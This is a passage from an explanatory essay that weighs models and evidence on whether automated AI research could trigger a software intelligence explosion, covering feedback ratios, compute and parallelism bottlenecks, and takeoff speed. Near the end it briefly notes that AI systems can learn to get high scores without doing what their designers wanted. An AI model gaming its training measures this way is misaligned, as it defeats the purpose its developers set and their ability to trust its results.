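4. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability.
5. Nine doublings, each 76 percent as long as the last, take about 17 months in total.

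With an r of 0.7, the same arithmetic makes the loop fade. In this second case, which is only an illustration, λ is 1 and β is 1.43, so each doubling takes about 35 percent longer than the last. All times in the table are in months.

| Doubling | Length if r is 1.4 | Time since start | Length if r is 0.7 | Time since start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 7.9 | 6.1 | 10.6 |
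| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 8.2 | 18.7 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 | 14.8 | 44.4 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.1 | 26.7 | 91.1 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 48.5 | 175.5 |

Nine doublings improve software about 500-fold. They take less than a year and a half in one case and more than 14 years in the other.

Even if the feedback loop fades, progress could be fast at first. Eth and Davidson also use an r of 0.7 in one example, but they assume the first doubling after full automation takes only a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software improves about 30-fold in ten months before the slowdown becomes severe. They very roughly compare this gain to the current yearly improvement in leading AI systems from software and hardware together.

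#### A lambda that is too high

A weakness of the tenfold example is its λ of 1.40. At that value, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times faster, as if each new person made all the others more productive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) caps λ at 1 because researchers who work in parallel duplicate effort. Ho and Whitfill themselves call exponents above 1 unrealistic.

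The high value comes from a lack of data. One average rate of progress per field is enough to estimate r, the ratio of λ to β, reasonably well, but not either number separately. A λ of 1.40 with a β of 1.01 and a λ of 0.75 with a β of 0.54 fit a steady trend equally well, since r is about 1.4 in both cases.

This affects how quickly progress accelerates, which depends on the difference between λ and β, but not whether it accelerates, which depends only on their ratio, r. If r stays the same and λ falls to 1, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. If λ falls to 0.75, it takes about 30 months. The 17-month figure is therefore probably too short for an r of 1.4, if progress starts at today's pace.

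### A workforce of millions

Progress might start much faster than it is today, because full automation could add a huge amount of research labour at once. Chan and colleagues estimate how much by dividing the text that one company's chips can generate in a day by the text that a day of research requires. OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models generated an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one working day. That makes the chips equivalent to about 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow that this estimate could be about ten times too high or too low, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. By comparison, the leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers.

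The estimate assumes that a system as good as a top researcher would need about as much computing power to run as today's systems do. Eth and Davidson point out that the first such system might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, though more efficient software would reduce the computing needed. The estimate also counts all the chips that OpenAI uses to run its models, including those that serve customers, so the company would have to give up most of its business to put all the copies to work on research.

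The growth model also gives results that are hard to believe for a workforce this large. If a company goes from 2,000 researchers to 20 million and λ is 0.75, its progress immediately becomes 1,000 times faster, so a year's worth takes less than nine hours. Eth and Davidson's own rough guess is that software's doubling time would fall only from about six months to a month or two.

Ho and Whitfill explain that the model goes wrong because it puts no limit on how many people can usefully work at once, so infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in no time. In practice, researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Economists developed the model for economies in which research labour and productivity grow by a few percent a year, and nobody has tested it on a workforce that grows thousands of times larger. The model is therefore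 a poor guide to the initial jump. It is more useful for asking whether progress would keep accelerating afterwards, although the lack of data on very large workforces is a problem there too.

### Software gains that needed more compute

The estimates based on paper counts attribute all past software progress to researchers. But developers were also increasing training compute four- to fivefold a year, and some software improvements help more in larger training runs.

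Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM, as Anson Ho describes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. In a very small training run, the transformer needed about 6 times less compute to reach the same performance. In a run 30 times larger, it needed 26 times less. If that trend continued up to the size of recent large training runs, the transformer would need more than 20,000 times less. This kind of saving grows as training runs get larger, even if nobody discovers anything new.

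According to Tadepalli, these experiments account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of 2,700 came from changes whose value depends on scale, which leaves a 2.6-fold gain from everything else over 11 years, or about 9 percent a year. If that were the only part that could continue with a fixed stock of chips, r would be around 0.1.

That is too pessimistic to serve as a best estimate. Gundlach and colleagues ran small experiments and extrapolated the results to runs about 100,000 times larger. They also did not test better training data or later stages of training. Still, the experiments show that r could be far lower with a fixed stock of chips than it was in the past.

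Ho also gives a reason to raise estimates of r. Most estimates assume that software improvements cut the compute needed for a given ability about threefold each year. After counting all stages of training, Ho's best guess is nearer to tenfold, with an 80 percent range of 2-fold to 50-fold. If research labour grew no faster than people had thought, this change would roughly double the estimate of r. But some of the faster progress may depend on growing compute. Ho concludes that a software intelligence explosion is less likely than it had seemed, but still possible.

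Better data could keep progress going without more chips. Ho points out that AI systems had recently improved without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data probably explains this more than gains that depend on scale do. If AI systems can also produce better training data and practice tasks, the number of chips matters less. Nobody has measured how much better data could make up for a lack of chips.

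### More researchers or better ones

Another assumption is that research labour grows in proportion to software quality, A. This holds if A measures how many copies of an AI system a developer can run on a given amount of compute, because doubling A then doubles the number of artificial researchers. But the available estimates mostly measure how much compute developers need to train a system. Developers can use the compute they save to train a more capable system instead of running more copies of the old one, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a more capable one is worth.

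Ho and Whitfill write that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that struggled to write coherent text, would probably change very little. If one brilliant researcher is worth more than any number of mediocre ones, gains in ability help research more than they do in the model, and r should be higher. But intelligence may also have improved much more slowly than efficiency, in which case r should be lower.

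Tadepalli avoids the problem by treating the two kinds of progress separately. In the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and so divides research into many tasks that all have to get done. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI gets done on them with a given amount of compute.

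An explosion then needs both efficiency and capability to improve quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does some tasks quickly, but progress is held back by the tasks that human researchers still have to do. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more tasks, so each gets less.

Each kind of progress has its own version of r. For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates that the work AI can do with a given amount of compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff grow about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth factors is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

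The estimate for capability is based on the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Each doubling of that length automates about 60 percent of the work that previously only people could do. Tadepalli attributes a little under half of the historical growth to software and gives a central estimate of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, and both values were above 1 in 49 percent of them. Tadepalli warns that the data are too weak to treat this as the probability of an explosion. The more informative result is that efficiency was the lower value in 80 percent of the simulations. An explosion occurred in 85 percent of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency progress, and in none of those in the slowest fifth. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress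 differ by a factor of ten.

The model may underestimate how much very capable systems would speed up research, because it treats an AI with better research judgement than any human as only more efficient at a task people can already do. It also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, which could make it overestimate the speedup.

Most estimates of r describe what would happen after full automation, but AI can speed up its own progress before then. Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each gain in AI ability has to help research for progress to keep accelerating. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On their figures, making algorithms about 2.7 times more efficient raises the score by 6.5 points. If r is 1, those 6.5 points have to make research about 2.7 times more productive, or about 15 percent per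 point. They roughly estimate that research productivity has risen by about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared, though that rate seems to be increasing.

Two of the co-authors also discuss the result in a note published by METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems. They think the most uncertain part of the calculation is how greater AI ability affects the pace of algorithmic progress, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

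## How sudden could the acceleration be?

If r stays above 1 after full automation, each doubling of software quality takes less time than the last, and the growth model predicts that software will become infinitely good in a finite time, which is impossible. In the tenfold example that Chan and colleagues work through, the first nine doublings take 17 months. Each doubling takes only about 76 percent as long as the one before, so the infinitely many that remain would take less than two months more, for a total of about 19 months.

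Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, and in this model any constant r above 1 leads to one. How sudden an explosion would be depends on when and how the model's curve fails, since a curve can fit well for a while and then fail. Ord examines this in detail.

Here r always means the ratio λ/β, but Ord uses the same letter for the exponent 1 + λ − β. Both are above 1 when λ is greater than β, but their values generally differ. For example, if λ is 0.75 and β is 0.54, the ratio is about 1.4 and the exponent is about 1.2.

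### A loop that runs in steps

The growth model treats improvement as continuous, as if every tiny gain went straight back into research. A real loop runs in steps, because a better AI system can't help with research until someone has built it. Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time. He compares the loop to a microphone picking up its own speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps of that length. A continuous equation describes this well enough because the steps are so short, but in AI research they can last months or years.

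If every generation of AI takes the same amount of time, there can be no singularity, however large the gains. Suppose each generation takes three months, and the first improves AI tenfold, the second a hundredfold, the third a thousandfold and the fourth ten-thousandfold. After a year, AI is ten billion times better. That is still finite, and it will be finite at every later date, because only a finite number of generations can have happened by then. The same is true if generations get shorter but never shorter than some minimum, even one second.

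A singularity therefore requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough for the total time to be finite. Generations of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, add up to two years. Generations of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. It passes five years at the 83rd generation and ten years after more than 12,000.

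Ord proves that a stepwise loop has a singularity if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. The generation times have a finite sum, so infinitely many generations fit into a limited period. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who wrote about dividing a journey into infinitely many parts.
2. The gains have no finite sum, so ability eventually passes every level.

Doing very well on one condition cannot make up for failing the other. In Ord's first example, each generation multiplies ability A by 2^A, but the loop never reaches a singularity because the generation times are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. In his second, the nth generation adds only 1/n to ability, and the loop still reaches a singularity because that generation takes 1/n^1.01, which shrinks very slightly faster than 1/n.

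Whether a loop has a singularity is a poor guide to how sudden it would be in practice. The second loop has one, but is far slower than the first over any period people would care about. If the first generation takes a year, the singularity arrives after about 100 years, and after 50 years ability has risen by less than 70 units. In the first loop, ability goes from 1 to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits in a little over two years.

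The theorem is more useful for separating self-sustaining acceleration from a singularity, which simpler models merge. In Tadepalli's model, for example, the conditions for both are the same. When the loop runs in steps, growth can keep accelerating without a singularity. Ord gives the example of an ability that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If the pattern continued, ability would rise about 310-fold in the first year but never become infinite.

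Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times. Doubling times wouldn't be a substitute because they combine the length of each generation with the size of its gain. If the gains grow fast enough, the doubling time can shrink towards zero even if every generation still takes three months.

### What a minimum step length does

Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, published a simple example of such an acceleration in 1985. Computers had been getting exponentially faster, and the example assumes that their speed doubles every two years. Suppose AI systems take over the work of making computers faster. After the first two-year doubling, the AI researchers running on those computers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months, and the infinite series of doublings is complete in four years.

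Now suppose that producing a new generation of chips takes some minimum time, however fast its designers think. The table gives computer speed as a multiple of the starting speed.

| Time since start | No minimum | One-month minimum | Six-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 years | infinite | 64 | 16 |
| 5 years | – | about 262,000 | 64 |
| 6 years | – | about 1.1 billion | 256 |

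The three versions are identical for the first three and a half years, so nobody could use the speed of progress in that period to tell which one was right. After that, computers still get about 4,000 times faster every year with a one-month minimum, which most people would call an explosion, but only four times faster every year with a six-month minimum.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times, the time each round of improvement takes, can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades, and finding a better way to train models could take months, while an agent could rewrite its own harness in seconds. The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. An agent that kept rewriting its harness would probably soon run out of useful changes if the model inside stayed the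 same.

### Four phases

If there is a minimum generation time, and each generation improves AI by a constant percentage, Ord expects an explosion to go through four phases:

1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI systems do more and more of the work. Generations get shorter, so the growth rate rises.
3. Generations can't get any shorter. AI again improves exponentially, but now at a machine pace.
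4. Improvements run out, and ability levels off.

Growth is faster than exponential only in the second phase. Suppose each generation is 50 percent better than the last, and the generation time falls from a year to a month. AI then goes from improving 1.5-fold a year to about 130-fold a year. How abrupt this feels depends on how long the change takes, and Ord doesn't date the phases. This also assumes that each generation improves by the same percentage. If each generation added a fixed amount instead, progress in the third phase would be linear.

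*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) finds another way to get steady growth at a higher rate. Like Ho and Whitfill, Trammell objects that standard models put no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Today's engineers, using today's tools, could not double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, however many of them worked on it. A larger team helps only if it can divide the work, which requires tools such as accurate simulators or software that coordinates many AI agents.

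Progress after full automation depends on how quickly these tools improve. If they keep up with the growing number of AI researchers, the usual prediction of an explosion stands. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology as a whole, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If they improve more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely. Trammell notes that hardly anyone has studied which case is right. The initial jump could still be large, because AI systems may be much easier to coordinate than people. Copies can start with the same knowledge and share their results directly.

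### How many years fit into one

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates the answer with a simulation. It starts when an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. The supply of chips stays fixed from then on. Each run draws four inputs at random from the following ranges.

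| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Increase in pace from twice as many researchers | 11% | 23% | 52% |

A year of progress means the amount AI recently gained in a year from software and hardware combined. Davidson and Houlden assume that software contributed half of this, so software alone would have to make six years' worth of its usual gains to produce three years of progress. They count about three years of progress from GPT-2 to ChatGPT and another three from ChatGPT to o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025.

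| Progress | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

Davidson and Houlden think 30 years of progress in one year would require a major new approach to AI, or far more room for improvement than they expect.

The one-year results depend mostly on the initial speed-up. If software progress becomes six times faster and stays at that speed for a year, that year brings three years of overall progress. Under the assumed range, the chance of an initial speed-up of at least 6 is about 60 percent. Ten years of progress in one year at a constant speed would need a speed-up of at least 20, which has a 17 percent chance. Both probabilities are almost the same as the simulation's results, so runs in which progress accelerates further must roughly balance runs in which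 it slows.

The feedback loop matters more over four months. In that time, 40 percent of runs produce three years of progress, but an initial speed-up alone could do this in only about 21 percent of runs. The rest get there because progress keeps accelerating. An initial speed-up alone could never produce ten years of progress in four months, so the 10 percent of runs that do so all depend on continued acceleration.

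#### Which inputs are judgement

Estimates of the initial speed-up are mostly opinion, because nobody has observed a research team with 900 times its usual labour. Davidson and Houlden used a survey of five researchers, whose answers imply that software progress would become 10 times faster when they estimate the total directly, or 28 times faster when they estimate each source of speed-up separately. A calculation based on interviews for *AI 2027* gave 21 times, and a simple economic formula gave 15. Davidson and Houlden reasonably chose a middle estimate of 8, lower than all of these, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easiest improvements.

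Davidson and Houlden start with an r of 1.4, estimated from image recognition data, then raise it to 4 and lower it to 1.2. They mostly give the same reasons as Eth and Davidson did for similar adjustments, but they also expect the easy improvements to be running out by the time of full automation. Their simulation assumes that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after software has gone through a sixth of the doublings needed to reach those limits.

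Two variants test other simplifications. In one, developers must use some of their software gains to shorten training runs, and the results hardly change. In the other, AI speeds up research gradually before full automation. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to about 30 percent, but this variant also assumes a higher r and more room for improvement, so it is weak evidence for a more sudden explosion.

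A second forecast, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), relies more on research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. In 38 percent of its simulations, better taste, without extra chips or better coding, is enough to make each doubling of AI's boost to research faster than the last. With the middle values, each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the last. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives a 30 percent chance that superintelligence follows the full automation of coding within a year, and a 60 percent chance that it follows within three. The model's own figures are 26 and 43 percent, which Lifland raised mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip-making and of the wider economy.

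The percentages in the two forecasts are not directly comparable because they measure different things. In both, a takeoff lasting about a year is a serious possibility, but this overlap is only limited confirmation because both forecasts depend on guesses about how useful a very large AI workforce would be.

### Where improvement would stop

The least certain input is how far software is from its limits. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the human brain does about 10^24 calculations in a lifetime of learning, and they assume that training the first AI system able to automate AI research takes about 10^28 calculations. On those figures, software could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning, or from 100 to a million times after allowing for uncertainty.

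Human learning could also be more efficient. People die before they have learned all that their brains could hold, spend little of their lives studying any one subject, and often have poor teachers. Signals in the brain are also slow. Davidson and Houlden guess how much efficiency would improve without each limitation and multiply the results, which gives a further gain of 10^4 to 10^14 times. They lower the upper figure to 10^10 because 10^14 seems extremely high and may count some gains twice. In total, software could become 10^6 to 10^16 times more efficient.

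Even the lower figure is far larger than any gain observed so far. The largest that Davidson and Houlden found in Epoch AI's data was about a hundredfold over three years, for systems at the level of GPT-2. Their range may still be right, since developers have been working on these systems for only a short time. But it is a guess about what is possible in principle, not about how much of that an AI company could achieve without more chips.

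Ord warns against assuming that an explosion would end in perfect intelligence. Even an ideal reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. Progress could stop well before that point, at the limits of neural networks or of silicon chips, or because nobody has recorded the information needed to train some skill. Explosions could therefore end at very different levels, and even a very abrupt one could stop not far above human ability.

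### How the scale changes the picture

The same progress can look sudden on one scale and steady on another, and neither scale is the true one. Before AlphaGo, Go programs improved linearly on the Elo scale, by about 200 points a year. But Elo ratings are logarithmic. A gain of 200 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by about three, so the programs' odds of winning grew exponentially.

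Some scales can even create a singularity. Suppose the share of tasks an AI system gets right rises by one percentage point a month.

| Month | Tasks done correctly | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 20 |
| 1 | 96% | 25 |
| 2 | 97% | 33 |
| 3 | 98% | 50 |
| 4 | 99% | 100 |
| 5 | 100% | infinite |

The last column reaches infinity, but the system has only become perfectly reliable at these tasks. It may still be slow, or unable to do other work. Ord compares this kind of singularity to one in the early mathematics of black holes, where a quantity became infinite at the edge of the hole only because of the coordinates physicists had chosen.

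METR's time horizon, one of the most widely used measures of AI progress, could behave this way. It is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland argues that an AI system will eventually outperform the best people at tasks of nearly every length. Its success rate would then be above 50 percent however long the task, so its time horizon would be infinite. Lifland expects the trend to curve upwards before that point. Such a curve would not by itself show that AI research was accelerating, since steady gains in skill could also produce it.

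Switching to a logarithmic scale can turn faster-than-exponential growth into something slower, but it cannot remove a singularity, because if a quantity grows without limit in a finite time, so does its logarithm. For less extreme accelerations, we can count how many years of earlier progress fit into one year. That count is the same whether we measure ability in Elo points or in odds, but it still depends on how the old trend would have continued.

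### A takeoff in days or hours

In 2014 Bostrom found it plausible that AI could go from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks. In a 2013 report, Yudkowsky allowed for anything from seconds to years. Davidson and Houlden call their own forecast more conservative than Bostrom's. They rely on recent evidence from machine learning, whereas Yudkowsky drew on chess programs, human evolution and economic growth.

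They expect three years of progress after full automation to produce AI that is significantly superhuman in many broad fields. With an initial speed-up of 32, the highest they allow, and no further acceleration, this would take more than two months. Software progress would have to be about 300 times faster than it has been for this to happen in a week, and more than 2,000 times faster for it to happen in a day. The fastest tenth or so of their simulations produce ten years of progress in four months, which requires an average speed-up of at least 60.

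For many rounds of improvement to produce a takeoff within days, each round would also have to take hours at most and improve something important. Harness changes and small adjustments to a model's weights can be that quick, but new training runs take longer. Trammell adds that some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones to finish. More chips allow more runs at once, but they don't remove this wait.

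None of this rules out one very large step. Davidson and Houlden assume smooth trends and say that their model leaves out radical new approaches to AI, which could make progress much faster than it predicts. Ord's theorem puts no limit on how much a single generation can gain. A company could spend three months training a system and find on the day it finished that the system was far more capable than the last one. To anyone who saw only the finished system, this would look like a takeoff in a day. The argument for such a jump relies on the sudden-takeoff view that one improvement can make an enormous difference, and doesn't require a rapid feedback loop.

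## What could slow or stop the loop?

The simplest growth model includes only software quality and research labour. Real AI research also needs chips for experiments, data, time, and people to do whatever AI can't. Any of these could run short as the number of artificial researchers grows. Chan and colleagues conclude from preliminary evidence that an explosion could overcome such limits, though they call the evidence mixed and in some cases indirect.

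Each limit would have a different effect. A shortage of compute could keep progress from accelerating at all. A few tasks that AI can't do would only cap the speed-up, possibly at a high level. A lack of clear feedback might leave AI far better than people at AI research and mathematics, but not at biology or management.

### Compute for experiments

Researchers have to train models to find out which ideas for better algorithms work, and a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments they can run. Adding artificial researchers could make the shortage worse, because they run on chips too. Cunningham and colleagues list the compute for experiments and the compute for running artificial researchers as two separate bottlenecks.

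A larger workforce would still help if it chose experiments more carefully or learned more from each one. The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another, based on how strongly the mix of the two responds to a change in their relative price. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. If σ is 1, companies will use twice as much compute per researcher. If σ is 2.58, they will use about six times as much (2^2.58 ≈ 6). If σ is 0, the mix doesn't change, because every researcher needs a fixed amount of compute.

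The table shows how much total research effort grows when labour increases and compute stays fixed, assuming that one percent more labour initially helps as much as one percent more compute.

| Research labour | σ = 2.58 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 4.6× | 3.2× | 1.8× | 1× |
| 100× | 35× | 10× | 1.98× | 1× |
| 1,000× | 330× | 32× | 2.0× | 1× |

If σ is 1 or more, research effort can grow without limit. If σ is below 1, it hits a ceiling. In this example, effort can at most double if σ is 0.5. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that, with σ below 1, a software intelligence explosion would require improvements to get easier to find as software got better. A constant team of human researchers could then cause an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

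They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. That gives a σ of 2.58, so compute would not prevent an explosion.

The estimate of the elasticity σ can drop from above 1 to below 1 if experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company responds by using 30 times as much compute per researcher. Measured in compute, σ is about 1.5, because 10^1.5 is about 30. But suppose the largest training runs grow 100-fold over the same period, and a useful experiment has to be a fixed fraction of their size. Each experiment then needs 100 times as much compute, so it costs ten times as much relative to wages. The company runs about 70 percent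 fewer experiments per researcher, so σ measured in experiments is only about 0.5.

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at −0.10 when they count experiments near the size of the largest training runs. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. Better algorithms would not solve the problem by themselves, because they make experiments and the largest training runs cheaper in the same proportion. A company could afford no more experiments at that scale than before.

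The evidence for this second estimate is weak. Whitfill and Wu did not have yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. In effect, this assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong. The first estimate uses better data, but it changed when they accounted for the size of training runs, which should not have happened. Neither estimate can settle the question, and both come from years when people did almost all the research.

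Much depends on how well researchers can learn from small experiments. A company with a third as much compute for research as for training can't run even one full-size experiment, but it can run about 330 at a thousandth of the size. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small training runs and that more research could plausibly improve the methods. If artificial researchers kept getting better at this, they could run a growing number of useful experiments on the same chips. But small experiments can mislead. The transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grew with scale, so a single small comparison would have greatly understated it.

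A shortage of compute looks like the most serious obstacle to a software intelligence explosion, because if σ is low, no amount of extra labour can overcome it. It is a much weaker obstacle to explosions in general, since AI could also help supply more chips. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50 percent chance that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, about 65 percent for a loop in which AI improves chip technology, and about 80 percent for one in which AI helps produce more chips. These figures are judgements, but their order makes sense because more chips directly relieve the shortage. An explosion that had to wait for new factories would start later and probably be less sudden.

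### Work that AI cannot do

Even if chips were plentiful, AI might be unable to do some part of the research. Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much a remaining slow step holds up a whole process. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science. If AI makes a share f of the work S times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/S)

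Making 40 percent of the work 90 times faster, for example, makes the whole only about 65 percent faster.

Now suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can take over tasks that account for 95 of them.

| Speed of AI at its tasks | Days on AI's tasks | Days on other tasks | Total days | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as people | 95 | 5 | 100 | 1× |
| 10× | 9.5 | 5 | 14.5 | 6.9× |
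| 100× | 0.95 | 5 | 5.95 | 17× |
| Infinitely fast | 0 | 5 | 5 | 20× |

If AI automates 95 percent of the work, the remaining 5 percent limits the speed-up to twentyfold, however good AI gets at the rest. Twenty years of progress in one year would still be an intelligence explosion on any reasonable definition. The speed-up would stay below threefold only if at least a third of the work could not be automated. Work that AI can't do therefore limits the size of an explosion, but rules one out only if it makes up a large share of the total.

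The remaining share may also shrink as AI improves, as it does in Tadepalli's model. If advances in AI halve the remaining 5 percent every three months, the cap on the speed-up rises from 20-fold to 320-fold within a year. In Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the speed-up in any field depends on how many of the tasks AI does, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow down the rest.

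Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, examine whether automation could overcome such bottlenecks. In their model, progress in one area of research can speed up progress in others. Better software can speed up research on chips, for example, and better chips can speed up research on software. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, and bottlenecks don't change this result if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. In one simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years.

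This is a good reply to the claim that any unautomated task must prevent an explosion, but it doesn't show that AI will take over the remaining tasks fast enough. The six-year simulation assumes from the start that AI does all software research. Chan and colleagues say that researchers lack data on which tasks will stay hard to automate and how much those tasks would slow progress.

### Steps that have to wait

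Some research steps can't start until others have finished. The longest step is usually the training run, which can take three months or more. Suppose a company spends nine months preparing each new model and three months training it. If artificial researchers did the preparation instantly, the company could train four models a year instead of one. To train more than four in sequence, it would have to shorten the training itself. Each model could still be a bigger improvement on the last than before.

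Chan and colleagues describe two ways to avoid some of the waiting. Developers can improve a finished model repeatedly, with further training or better tools, instead of starting again. They can also use more efficient methods to reach a given ability with less training. A tenfold gain in efficiency could cut a 90-day run to nine days, but the new model would be no more capable than the old one. If developers used the gain to train a better model instead, the run would take as long as before.

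Nobody knows how far either method can go. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, having developers use some of their software gains to shorten training runs hardly changed the results. Long training runs are therefore a good reason to doubt that a takeoff could happen in days, but they don't count much against one that takes a year.

#### A million researchers at once

Trammell's limit on parallel research could also keep progress from accelerating if the tools for dividing up the work improve too slowly. If a company has a million artificial researchers but can usefully coordinate only 10,000, another million will add nothing until the company has better tools.

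Researchers have to use earlier results to decide what to try next, because they can't try everything at once. Even if each of a model's ten trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be far too many possible models to store, let alone test. If a problem takes 20 rounds of experiments and each round takes a day, a larger team can try more ideas in each round but still needs 20 days.

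Copies of one AI system may also think too much alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did, because the two physicists disagreed in useful ways. Today's AI teams are less varied than human teams of the same size, though Trammell expects that developers will eventually be able to change this. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts more generally that large groups of agents would greatly increase what AI can do.

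Trammell thinks that automation will still probably produce an explosion, and that the limit on parallel work may not even delay it. In the past, a shortage of researchers usually held back progress more than the difficulty of coordinating them, so we can learn little from historical data about where the limit lies. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. This would show how large a group can get before additional agents mostly duplicate one another's work.

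### Data and clear feedback

AI systems learned much of what they know from text people put on the internet. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of such text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. People may also struggle to provide useful examples for systems better than they are.

Recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied less on human examples. A model tries to solve a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempts that succeeded. This works well where a computer can check answers quickly. It is harder to apply in biology, where checking an idea may take months in a laboratory, or in management, where people may never agree on whether a decision was right.

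AI research has some of the same advantages as mathematics. An agent can change a training method, run it, and measure whether the new model improved. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, gives several measures the agent could use: how well a model predicts unseen text, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it can solve, and whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

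Patel discusses Cindy Wu's objection that finding good measures is most of the work. People have to turn vague goals into tasks that a computer can score, and AI systems can learn to get high scores without doing what the designers wanted. Wu thinks that saying AI will automate the data side of research sidesteps this problem.

Patel replies that advances in learning methods tend to be general. Researchers designed the transformer to improve machine translation, but it also worked for predicting text and generating images. Developers first tested reasoning methods on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and these methods later proved useful in many other fields. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, also compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better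 designs did. The main improvements came from new ways to filter text and produce artificial training data, which machine learning researchers can develop without expertise in other fields.

This is a good answer for the first stage of training, where predicting unseen text is both the task and the test. It is less convincing for later stages, which may need practice tasks that only specialists can write or judge. As an example of how uneven the results can be, Patel says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous open problems in mathematics, but can't do a video editor's job.

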